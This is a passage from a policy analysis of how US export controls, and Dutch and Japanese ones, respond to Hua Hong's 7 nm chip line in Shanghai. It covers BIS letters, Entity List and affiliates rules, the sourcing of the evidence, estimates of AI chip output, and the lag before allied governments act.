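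One questioner then described a research fab that made only prototypes, none for sale, and had no capacity for serial production. BIS gave no ruling and invited the company to send more details, for instance by requesting an advisory opinion. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* also reported that BIS left this question unanswered.

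The gap is narrow, but it matters because every 7 nm line begins with trial wafers. Suppose a company runs those trials inside a 28 nm fab and BIS counts them as development. The building would then count as producing only 28 nm chips, so even a seller who knew about the trials could argue that the control did not yet apply. The argument gets weaker as the company installs enough tools for regular output, because the questioner's fab could not produce in series at all. It fails if the seller knows that volume production is the next step, because the chips "will be" advanced.

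According to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), BIS's answers are informative but not binding, and companies that want to rely on one should confirm it through a licence application or an advisory opinion. A toolmaker can therefore get an official view on a particular fab before shipping, but it has no reason to ask unless it has doubts.

These uncertainties probably explain little of the delay. Section 744.23 also lets BIS require a licence for sales to a particular buyer when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of a restricted use. BIS does not first have to prove that production has started, so it can impose the requirement while the building is unfinished or the fab is running only a pilot line.

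### How officials identify an advanced line

Officials have to connect a company, an advanced process and a particular building, but most kinds of evidence establish only one or two of these.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings and websites | Planned processes, capacity and sites | Whether the plan is current or complete |
| Tenders and trade records | Types and numbers of tools | What the tools will make, and sometimes where |
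| Satellite images | When a building went up, and whether it connects to another | What happens inside |
| Chip teardowns | That a company has made chips on an advanced process | Which building made them |
| Licence applications and questions to toolmakers | What buyers have told sellers | Sales for which nobody sought a licence |
| Intelligence | Undisclosed plans, customers and test results | Whether officials can share it or act on it openly |

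Teardowns are the strongest proof of a process, but the test applies to individual buildings. If SMIC has several suitable fabs, a seller cannot tell from the chip alone which of them needs a licence. Satellite images show a building's boundaries, which matter under the rule on connected buildings, but not the process inside.

Company documents are a useful guide to a chipmaker's plans when it wants investors, customers or local officials to know them. Since 2022, a Chinese chipmaker with an advanced process has had a strong reason to hide its plans. Huali's website described Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm facility, which would have reassured a tool seller who checked it.

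BIS has some sources that outside analysts lack. Licence applications name the buyer and the intended use, and officials can ask American toolmakers directly about their customers. But a toolmaker that reports its suspicions may lose the customer. Inspections are little help because BIS officials can visit a Chinese buyer only with the cooperation of the Chinese government, which has no interest in exposing a 7 nm line.

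Intelligence can provide the earliest evidence, since it may reveal a company's plan before the company orders any tools. An American toolmaker has to obey a BIS letter whether or not it sees the evidence, but an allied government will usually want to judge the evidence for itself, and sharing it could expose the source. The US may therefore be able to cut off American tools based on early intelligence that is too sensitive to use to persuade allies to do the same.

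If officials act on weak evidence and cut off an ordinary fab by mistake, American companies lose sales and the buyer turns to foreign tools.

### Letters, rules and listings

Once officials have identified a line, BIS can act in three main ways.

| | Is-informed letter | Published rule | Entity List addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A senior BIS official | BIS, usually after other agencies review the draft | A committee of several departments, by majority vote |
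| When it takes effect | On receipt, even by telephone | On the date in the rule, sometimes weeks later | Usually on or near publication |
| Whom it binds | The recipient | Every seller of the items it covers | Every seller to the named organisation |
| How to undo it | BIS withdraws the letter | BIS publishes another rule | The committee votes unanimously |

The fastest way to control a new fab is by letter, which BIS chose for Hua Hong in April 2026. Under section 744.23, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give this notice. It can be oral if written notice follows within two working days. The letter can cover any item subject to the EAR, and the recipient can no longer say it thought the fab made older chips.

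A letter binds only its recipient, so other American sellers may not know it exists. The public may not find out either, unless the recipient discloses it to investors or somebody leaks it.

BIS can make up for this later by sending letters to individual companies, as it did in 2022. That summer it told Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA that they needed licences to supply Chinese fabs making chips below 14 nm. Lam Research and KLA disclosed the restriction to investors in late July. In August BIS sent letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD covering their most powerful AI chips. On 7 October it issued its first broad rule on chips and chipmaking tools, which extended the requirements in these private letters to all companies.

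The toolmakers received their letters at least ten weeks before the rule came out. During that time, the largest American suppliers faced restrictions that their smaller American competitors did not. The rule went further than the letters because it started at the 16/14 nm generation and also covered fabs whose process the seller did not know. BIS did not have to invite public comments first because the law exempts export control rules from that requirement.

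A later rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers had until 31 December to comply with its new tool controls. This left fabs four weeks to speed up deliveries.

BIS also has an intermediate option that would suit a single fab. Under section 744.23, it can inform sellers about a particular buyer through a published amendment as well as by individual letter. A published notice could name one building and bind every seller of items subject to the EAR. BIS used the same technique in section 744.6, where it "informs" all Americans through the published text that they need a licence for work on advanced Chinese chips. The fab would still learn from a public notice that the cut-off was coming or had come, and BIS would probably find the notice harder to drop quietly in a trade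 negotiation.

The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations are on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members represent the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. The committee's published procedure calls for a vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president, so a contested listing can take much longer.

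To list an organisation, the committee needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is involved in activities against US interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It does not need proof of production. In December 2024 BIS described some of its new listings as intended to impair "current or potential" advanced production. A majority convinced by the evidence could therefore list the owner of an unfinished fab before any tools arrived.

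A listed fab may still be able to receive some tools. The December 2024 rules created an exception, called Restricted Fabrication Facility, for certain listed fabs that do not yet make advanced chips. It applies only where the fab's entry on the list refers to it, and it lets sellers ship many ordinary items without individual licences. According to *New BIS License Type C72*, sellers must in return report installed equipment within 30 days, confirm each year that the fab is not making advanced chips, and tell BIS within one business day if they learn that it is.

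This is the closest the US rules come to monitoring a possible conversion as it happens. The reports would give BIS a record of which machines a fab has and which company is responsible for each. But the seller doesn't have to report a change until it learns of it, and by then the fab may have installed most of what it needs.

### Majority-owned affiliates

An Entity List entry covers only the organisation it names, so a listed chipmaker can set up a new subsidiary to own its next fab. BIS tried to close this gap with the affiliates rule of September 2025. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed organisations own at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

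The rule adds together the shares of different listed owners, so a fab counts as listed if one listed company owns 35% of it and another owns 15%. The same calculation then applies to whatever the fab owns, so anything it half-owns is also covered, as Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* explains. A seller who knows that a listed company has a stake but cannot find out how large it is has to apply for a licence.

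For a new fab owned by a listed company, this would remove the delay while officials notice the subsidiary and add it to the list. The restriction would apply from the day the listed owner acquired its half share, usually long before the first tools arrived. The benefit would depend on the terms of the parent's own listing, which were originally loose for SMIC.

Companies could still plan around the rule fairly easily. It counts ownership but not control, so a listed chipmaker could run a fab without the rule covering it if the chipmaker held 49% and an unlisted state fund held the rest. BIS regards a large minority stake as a red flag that calls for more checks, but such a stake does not trigger the rule automatically. The rule also does not extend from a listed subsidiary to its parent, or cover a new fab whose owners are all unlisted.

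BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after only six weeks, as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but days before then, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with China, according to Kharon.

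In the meantime, sellers cannot ignore an affiliate's listed owner. A seller would probably breach existing rules by supplying tools to a subsidiary that is buying them as a front for its parent, and section 744.23 applies to an advanced fab whoever owns it. But both protections depend on someone finding out what the subsidiary is doing with the tools, which would not have been necessary under the affiliates rule.

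## What happened with Hua Hong's 7 nm line in Shanghai?

Huali began developing a 7 nm process in 2025. Five to sixteen months later, in April 2026, US letters restricted tool shipments to two of Hua Hong's plants. Huali planned to start production about eight months after that. Outsiders cannot calculate the fab lag because Huali has not disclosed when it ordered its tools or when they arrived. The lag had probably not ended by early December 2026, because there was no public sign that the Netherlands or Japan had stopped all sales to the same plants.

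### The companies called Hua Hong

State-owned Hua Hong Group controls both Hua Hong Semiconductor and Huali Microelectronics, according to Caixin Global's *China's No. 2 Chip Foundry to Absorb Chipmaking Sibling in State-Backed Consolidation* (2025). Hua Hong Semiconductor, listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, mostly uses older processes to make specialised chips such as image sensors and power-management chips. Huali concentrates on logic chips. Its Fab 5 makes 55–40 nm chips, and Fab 6 is the most advanced of the group's seven fabs, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report.

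In August 2025 the listed company Hua Hong Semiconductor agreed to buy 97.5% of Huali Microelectronics. It later valued the deal at 8.27 billion yuan, according to TrendForce. Reuters' article on the 7 nm line mentioned the purchase and a plan to raise another 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) for upgrades and research at Huali. A reader could easily conclude that Hua Hong Semiconductor was buying and funding the 7 nm line.

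In a May 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, Hua Hong Semiconductor said it was buying only Huali's 65/55 nm and 40 nm business, which can process 38,000 wafers a month. The group's contract chipmaking below 40 nm would stay with an affiliate, identified only as "Company A", and its subsidiaries. Fab 6 makes 28/22 nm chips, so it must be part of the business that Hua Hong Semiconductor was not buying.

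Hua Hong Semiconductor named 13 of the 15 other companies its parents control, but withheld the names of Company A and another chipmaker, "Company B". One of the 13 is Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit, which is the most likely owner of Fab 6 and is separate from the company Hua Hong Semiconductor was buying. Company B might own Fab 8a, but that is a guess because Hua Hong Semiconductor gave no locations.

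The company also told the exchange that a chipmaker settles a fab's process generation when it first invests in the fab, and that going below 40 nm requires advances in deposition, etching and lithography at the same time. It had reason to stress this because it had to show that it would not compete with its sister companies. If Reuters is right about Fab 6, the group did not treat the original choice of process there as final.

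The ownership would matter more if the United States used the Entity List, because a listing has to name the right company. An entry for Hua Hong Group alone would not extend to Hua Hong Semiconductor even if BIS revived the affiliates rule, because the group owns well under half of it. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Major and Connected Transaction* (2025) put the group's stake at 20.12% in August 2025 and set the price of the new shares at 43.34 yuan. At that price, the group would own about 28% even if it had received every new share. Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*, reported that Hua Hong Semiconductor completed the share issue in September 2026 and is now called Hua Hong Grace.

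### From the first trials to the April letters

Research on 7 nm chips began at Fab 6 in 2025, according to Reuters. Chinese equipment suppliers supported it, including SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker that tested its machines at a facility in Shenzhen that year. Reuters could not determine which major suppliers were involved. The line almost certainly depends mainly on foreign machines, though, because Hua Hong had been installing them at Fab 6 since 2018 and Chinese toolmakers could not yet equip a fab anywhere near 7 nm on their own.

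By March 2026 Huali had at least one outside customer, Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips. Biren was using the 7 nm line for a tape-out, in which a designer hands over a finished design so that the fab can make prototypes. After the United States put Biren on a trade blacklist in 2023, it lost access to TSMC, and its only other domestic option was SMIC. The tape-out suggests that Fab 6 had at least one usable machine for every step of the 7 nm process, even if 28 nm production shared some of them. It does not show that Huali had finished the prototypes or that they worked.

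Huali planned to expand beyond its initial few thousand wafers a month. Huawei, a much larger customer than Biren, intended to move some of its AI chip production there. Beijing also supported demand by encouraging Chinese companies to buy domestic AI chips, even though Washington had eased its rules enough for Nvidia to sell its second-most-powerful AI chips in China.

Huali may not have needed many new tools for the first stage. If a 7 nm wafer takes 2.4 times as much equipment as a 28 nm wafer, as the difference in cost suggests, a 7 nm line for 3,000 wafers a month would need as much equipment as a 28 nm line for about 7,200, or 18% of the 40,000 a month that Fab 6 was designed for. Huali would still have had to buy any tools the older line lacked, such as more precise inspection equipment.

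The Commerce Department sent its is-informed letters to at least a handful of companies in the week of 20–24 April 2026. Reuters' sources believed that these included Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. The letters covered tools and other materials for Fab 6 and Fab 8a. Fab 8a does not appear on Huali's website, and the sources believed it was still under construction. The Standard reported that the letters were also meant to stop shipments to Huali, so it is unclear whether Fab 5, which makes only older chips, lost its American supplies too.

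The letters came late for Fab 6, which already had years of accumulated tools, so they could stop only additions, replacements and whatever else their terms covered. They may have come early for Fab 8a, which may have had few tools or none if it was still a building site. Hua Hong's earlier projects received their first machines 15 to 18 months after construction began, but nobody has published when work started on Fab 8a.

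### How long the United States took

Reuters reports only that development began in 2025. The work could have begun as early as January, and it must have begun by November, when McGuire told Congress about it.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Start of 7 nm development to the letters | 5 to 16 months |
| McGuire's testimony to the letters | About 5 months |
| Reuters' report of 16 March to the letters | 35 to 39 days |
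| Letters to the planned start of production | About 8 months |
| Letters to early December 2026, with no known allied ban | Over 7 months |

Officials probably took longer to act than the five weeks between the Reuters report and the letters, because McGuire had described the 7 nm process to Congress four months before Reuters presented it as previously unreported. The timing also doesn't show that the article prompted the letters. Earlier in April, members of Congress had introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied controls into line with American ones, and it named Hua Hong, as TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) noted. President Trump was also due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. The department did not wait for that meeting, though it may have preferred private letters to a public rule because of it.

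The missing dates matter more than any of these, because the first delivery for the new line could have happened at almost any point after development began. If Huali bought machines for its first trials in early 2025, American companies could have been supplying the line for more than a year before the letters. If it ran the trials on its 28 nm machines and ordered the rest only in 2026, the letters may have arrived before the first delivery, in which case the American part of the lag would be zero.

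The letters most plausibly came after the tools for development had arrived but before many of the tools for volume production had. Biren's tape-out suggests that Huali had a full set of usable tools by March. Fab 6's history weakly suggests a later date. When the fab was new, its first tools arrived five months before its first wafers, and the same interval before the end of 2026 would put the first deliveries around the end of July, three months after the letters. But a company that expects a ban has good reason to order early.

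### How good the evidence is

Most of the story comes from people who spoke to Reuters on condition of anonymity. The number of people behind each claim varies.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fab 6 makes 28/22 nm chips | Huali's website |
| The group keeps its work below 40 nm outside the listed company | Hua Hong Semiconductor's reply to the Shanghai exchange |
| Huali is preparing a 7 nm process | Four people who spoke to Reuters; McGuire's testimony |
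| Huawei is collaborating on it | Three of those four |
| Initial capacity will be a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 | Two of the four |
| Biren is using the line for a tape-out | One of the four |
| Work began at Fab 6 in 2025 with SiCarrier's help | One other person |
| The Commerce Department sent the letters | Two people who spoke to Reuters in April |
| Fab 8a is under construction | Unnamed sources in the same April report |
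| Huawei will move some AI chip production from SMIC | Other unnamed sources in that report |

Later coverage adds little independent support. TrendForce and the Washington think tank FDD both took their accounts of the letters from Reuters. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) also described the order, which covered certain shipments to two plants, more broadly as a ban on equipment sales to "several facilities". The Commerce Department declined to comment, and Hua Hong, Huawei and the three American toolmakers did not immediately respond to Reuters. In 2022 Lam Research and KLA disclosed similar letters to investors within weeks, but no such disclosure about the April 2026 letters has come to light.

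It is fairly certain that the 7 nm project exists, because McGuire described it before Reuters did and Hua Hong Semiconductor has confirmed that an affiliate, which it would not name, makes logic chips below 40 nm. The letters probably exist too, because Reuters gave details about the two plants and nobody has issued a denial. The 2025 start date and SiCarrier's role each depend on one person's account, so the sixteen-month upper limit on the American delay does too.

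### What 3,000 wafers a month would mean in AI chips

A line that processes 3,000 wafers a month gets through 36,000 a year. How many AI chips those wafers yield depends on the size of each die (the piece of silicon cut from the wafer) and on the share of dies that work. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of area S in square millimetres, a common approximation is

dies per wafer = π × 300² / (4S) − π × 300 / √(2S).

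The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

Huali has not published the die sizes or yield of its 7 nm line, so both are assumed here. AI dies are usually large, so the central case uses a die of 650 mm², about three-quarters of the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure. A wafer holds 82 dies of that size, and the central case assumes that 40% of them work. Analysts have called SMIC's 7 nm yields weak, according to Dawn, and a new line would probably start below SMIC's level.

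| Die area | Dies per wafer | Working dies a year at 20% yield | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mm² | 111 | 0.8 million | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |
| 650 mm² | 82 | 0.6 million | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| 800 mm² | 64 | 0.5 million | 0.9 million | 1.4 million |

The central estimate is 1.2 million working dies a year, with a range of 0.5 to 2.4 million. Some AI chips contain two dies, and making only those would halve the number of finished chips to about 600,000, with a range of 0.2 to 1.2 million. "A few thousand" wafers could mean 2,000 or 5,000, and the results would change in proportion. These figures are for a full year at full capacity with every wafer going to AI chips, which Huali could not reach before 2027.

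These numbers are large compared with the US government's assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Under the central assumptions, 200,000 two-die chips need only about 1,000 wafers a month. Either the assumptions are too optimistic, or SMIC used most of its 7 nm wafers for other products, or something other than wafers limited Huawei's output. Memory is the obvious candidate. If memory was the constraint, a line making dies for 600,000 chips a year would be of limited use until the memory supply improved.

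### Reactions to the letters

On 28 April, the day Reuters reported the letters, Applied Materials' shares fell 5.8%, KLA's 4.7% and Lam Research's 3.1%. Lam's shares fell least, although China had recently provided about 35% of its quarterly revenue, compared with 30% of Applied's, according to TrendForce. Investors were perhaps reacting to the risk of wider restrictions as much as to the loss of two plants, and other news may also have moved the shares.

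One of Reuters' sources said that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales. The first 7 nm line alone is unlikely to account for that much. Tools for 10,000 wafers a month at 28 nm cost about $1 billion in 2019. At 2.4 times the cost per wafer, a 7 nm line for 3,000 wafers a month would need roughly $0.7 billion of tools from all suppliers together. Prices have probably risen since then, but losses in the billions would still imply that Fab 8a will be much larger than the first line, or that the estimate includes several years of expansion and Fab 6's older business.

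McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the letters "an overdue and welcome first step" but argued that they would have no effect unless they covered everything American toolmakers ship, including from overseas subsidiaries. Lam Research and Applied Materials both build machines in South-East Asia and could fill the same orders from there if the letters covered only exports from the United States. BIS has not published the letters' wording, so it is unclear whether they prevent this. McGuire probably overstated the point, since even narrower letters would delay some deliveries while the companies rearranged production.

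China's official response was mild. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, expressed hope that the United States would help keep global supply chains stable and trade running smoothly, according to Morales in *US stops exports of tools to China's number two chip maker*.

### The line in late 2026

By early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that Huali had begun 7 nm production. The project was not necessarily late, because its target was the end of the year. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reported that Chinese AI chip designers were still competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity in July, so Huali was evidently not yet a major alternative.

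BIS does not appear to have turned the April letters into a rule. It issued a new rule on 16 November, but that rule covers chips rather than chipmaking tools. It restricts remote access to advanced American chips and requires licences to ship them to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where US officials saw a high risk of diversion to China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded much more harshly this time, accusing Washington of "economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

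The November rule could make Huali's line more valuable. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that Chinese AI chip companies responded by strengthening ties with domestic suppliers. Industry insiders cited in the article thought the damage would depend partly on whether Chinese manufacturers had enough capacity.

It is not publicly known whether foreign companies kept supplying Fab 6 and Fab 8a after April. ASML had declined to discuss deliveries when Reuters asked in March. Hua Hong's other fabs did keep receiving equipment. 陈 (2026) reported in *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期* that by the end of June, two months after the letters, the group had moved in all the process tools for its second Wuxi line. But many of those tools must have arrived before April, and Hua Hong did not name the suppliers. Reuters' sources did not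 mention Wuxi among the restricted sites, so American companies could presumably still sell ordinary tools there.

The letters have not obviously hurt the listed company. *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* (Li, 2026) reports that it had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and that its profit rose 147.1%. Those results exclude Fab 6, so they don't show how the 7 nm line is doing. In September the company announced a third Wuxi line, for 55,000 wafers a month, which will need its own complete set of tools.

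## Why do allied governments restrict the same fab later, or not at all?

The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports by type of tool. Neither has a rule like the American one that keeps ordinary machines out of advanced fabs, and their laws don't require them to act when the United States cuts off a particular plant. The Netherlands took 4 to 11 months to follow US additions to the tool list, and Japan took 9.5 months to follow the first of them. More than seven months after the April letters, neither country had publicly acted against Hua Hong's two plants.

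### What Dutch law controls

The Dutch controls began with an order in the government gazette, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). Since 1 September 2023, it has required companies to get the trade minister's permission to export certain chipmaking tools from the Netherlands to any destination outside the EU. The order does not mention China.

An applicant for a Dutch export licence must name the buyer and the final user, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the machine is for. Dutch officials therefore look at individual fabs, but only when the machine is on the control list. They decide case by case, and the Government of the Netherlands stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that the licence requirement "is not an export ban".

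The list identifies lithography machines by two measurements. One is the smallest feature the machine can print, which the order calculates as

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion scanners use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum resolvable feature size of 36 nm. Its dry scanners use the same wavelength but have an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nm. The Dutch controls apply at 45 nm or below, so they cover the immersion scanners but not the dry ones.

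The other measurement is overlay, the error when a scanner aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed. The 2023 order covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which were ASML's best models. An amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), raised the limit to 2.40 nm and so added the NXT:1980i, the older model that can also make 7 nm chips.

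A further amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025. It added more deposition and cleaning tools, inspection machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, and software for optimising masks. It also covers any upgrade that raises the hourly output of a listed immersion scanner by at least 1%. The national list still has no entry for ordinary etching machines. Most of its deposition entries cover one demanding process each, such as filling gaps less than 25 nm wide, so ordinary deposition machines are not covered either.

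Dutch officials have weaker powers over a machine that is on no control list. EU law lets them tell an exporter that it needs a licence, but mainly when the goods may be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. A commercial production line for AI chips doesn't easily fit either description. The EU's arms embargo on China also rests on a 1989 political declaration, so lawyers can dispute whether it counts for this purpose.

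The other option is Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, the legal basis for the 2023 order. The regulation governs goods with both civilian and military uses, and Article 9 lets a member state require export licenses for unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. A minister could perhaps use it to cover every tool going to an advanced fab. That would be a new use of the power, and a company that lost sales could challenge in court the claim that an ordinary etching machine threatens public security.

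Drafting is not what holds the Dutch back. The September 2024 amendment took effect five days after the minister signed it.

### What Japanese law controls

Japan's controls rest on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers. In May 2023 METI published an amendment adding 23 types of chipmaking tool to its control list from 23 July. The additions include cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography machines, so they affect Tokyo Electron directly. They apply to all destinations, but exporters can use simpler bulk licences for about 40 friendly countries and regions, while a shipment to China needs an individual licence.

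Like the Dutch list, the Japanese one defines advanced machines by technical thresholds. Tokyo Electron can sell an etching machine that falls below those thresholds to a 28 nm fab or a 7 nm fab without an individual licence. METI can inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, much as BIS does by letter, and it publishes a list of foreign organisations that call for extra checks. Both powers are about weapons, so METI cannot use them because it suspects a fab will make 7 nm chips unless it can link the goods to a weapons programme or a military user.

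| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a listed tool to a particular fab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require a licence for any tool going to an advanced fab | Yes, under section 744.23 | No such rule | No such rule |
| Notify one exporter that an unlisted tool needs a licence | Yes, if there is a risk of advanced chip production | Yes, mainly for weapons or military use | Yes, for weapons concerns |
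| Name buyers publicly | Entity List | No comparable list | List of foreign end users, for weapons concerns |

### Has either country acted against Hua Hong?

No Dutch or Japanese measure against Hua Hong is publicly known. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, did mention the company in written questions, which the trade minister answered on 12 May 2026. But they were asking whether an American bill would stop ASML from selling to Hua Hong and other Chinese chipmakers, or from servicing their machines.

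This silence proves little about scanners, because governments don't normally publish licence decisions. ASML has needed a Dutch licence for every NXT:1980i it ships from the Netherlands to China since September 2024, and the government may have refused one for Fab 6 or approved several. In June 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, called the Dutch checks extremely robust but would not discuss individual cases, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026).

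The 2023 order also allows the Dutch minister to revoke a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy. ASML disclosed on 1 January 2024 that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of its best immersion models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

The part of fab lag due to allied governments therefore has different causes for different tools. The Netherlands can keep the next immersion scanner out of Fab 6 just by refusing an application, which it can do quietly. But Japan would need a new rule or evidence of a weapons link to keep out an ordinary etching machine from Tokyo Electron.

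### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement has not supplied a common list

The obvious place to agree on a common list would be the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that has coordinated export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996. Its members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia, but not China. They share a list of controlled goods, but each applies it through its own laws and decides its own licences.

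The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its control list by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block an addition. The other main members have restricted chip exports to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which gives Moscow little reason to help them tighten the rules for China. The process was slow even before the war, because members normally approved changes once a year and then had to write them into national law.

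Governments have worked around this by adopting matching controls separately. On 6 September 2024, BIS published controls it described as consistent with those of its international partners. Six weeks later, the Netherlands published the *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024) in the Staatscourant, requiring licences for goods missing from the EU's list. Some entries in the two documents share the same code.

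In September 2025 the European Commission added all of these goods to the EU-wide list, along with ASML's best immersion scanners. According to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), the change took effect on 15 November 2025, more than 26 months after the Dutch began controlling those scanners. The NXT:1980i stayed on the national list, so the Netherlands still controls it alone.

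Even without Russia, Wassenaar would not solve most of the problem with Hua Hong, because its lists describe goods, not fabs. A common entry for advanced deposition machines would stop members from selling them freely to China, but they could still sell ordinary ones to a 7 nm line.

### How long the allies took to follow earlier US rules

The United States issued its first broad rule on 7 October 2022 without waiting for its allies. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an informal, unpublished agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023. Japan's new controls took effect 5.9 months after the agreement, and the Dutch controls 7.2 months after it. The table instead shows delays from the US rules, based on the day each rule became public.

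| US step | Allied step | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| First broad rule, 7 October 2022 | Informal agreement, 27 January 2023 | 3.7 |
| First broad rule, 7 October 2022 | Japanese controls, 23 July 2023 | 9.5 |
| First broad rule, 7 October 2022 | Dutch controls, 1 September 2023 | 10.8 |
| Older immersion scanners, 17 October 2023 | Dutch extension, 7 September 2024 | 10.7 |
| 24 more types of equipment, 2 December 2024 | Dutch extension, 1 April 2025 | 4.0 |
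| Letters on Hua Hong, 20–24 April 2026 | None known by early December 2026 | More than 7 |

The first Dutch delay was longer in practice because ASML had licences to ship its best immersion scanners to China until the end of 2023, nearly 15 months after the first US rule.

The Dutch delay in restricting older immersion scanners was less serious than it looks, because the scanners were already under some US control. In October 2023, BIS set a de minimis threshold of zero for those bound for advanced fabs, so a single controlled American part brought a Dutch machine under US law. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes this as a way to force the Netherlands to align. The threshold did not apply if the exporting country had the machine on its own control list, so when the Dutch added the NXT:1980i in September 2024, ASML began applying for export licences to the Dutch government instead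 of the US government.

By the third US rule, the governments seem to have been coordinating. The Dutch published their new list on 15 January 2025, only six weeks after the US rule, and gave companies 76 days to prepare.

All the completed delays in the table are for controls on types of tool. The United States also introduced an end-use control in the same October 2022 rule, and almost 50 months later there was still no sign of a Dutch or Japanese equivalent.

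Even the delays in restricting types of tools would be long for a new fab. Suppose a line designed for 10,000 wafers a month is due to receive its tools evenly over a year, and the United States cuts off American supplies on the day of the first delivery. If other suppliers could fully replace the American ones for the next 10.8 months, the line would still end up with capacity for 9,000 wafers a month.

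### The December 2024 rule and its exemptions

BIS wrote two foreign direct product rules in December 2024. One covers advanced tools going anywhere in China. The other covers a much wider range of tools, including many ordinary ones, but only when the buyer is a company whose Entity List entry is marked footnote 5.

The footnote 5 rule applies to a foreign-made machine if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product, or if it contains a component from such a plant. BIS warned that a tool with even one chip is probably covered, which would include practically every ASML scanner and Tokyo Electron etching machine.

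But neither rule generally applies to machines shipped from the Netherlands, Japan or the other 31 exempt countries. BIS explained that the governments of these countries belong to multilateral export control groups such as Wassenaar and "have the authority to control key [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern". BIS based the exemption on that authority and did not require the governments to use it against a particular fab.

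A second exemption, for countries outside the 33, does depend on equivalent controls. Rhodium Group gives the examples of South Korea and Singapore, whose toolmakers need US licences for the covered products until their governments adopt similar rules. The rule sets no such condition on the exemption for the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. Germany had resisted alignment when the rule came out and was exempted anyway, and BIS would have to publish another rule to take the exemption away from any of the three. Rhodium reads their exemption as conditional too, because Washington could withdraw it if they failed to align, which is a fair account of the political pressure.

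The exemptions also weaken the American control. As under section 744.23, an American company can usually get case-by-case review of a licence application by pointing to a foreign-made machine that does the same job and needs no licence.

The footnote 5 provisions do not apply to Hua Hong. BIS gave the footnote 5 designation to 16 organisations, including subsidiaries of SMIC and several fabs connected to Huawei. Huali was not on the Entity List when McGuire testified in November 2025. To use these provisions to stop Tokyo Electron's ordinary tools from reaching Fab 6, BIS would have to add the relevant Hua Hong company to the Entity List with that designation and remove Japan's exemption.

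### Foreign toolmakers and American plants abroad

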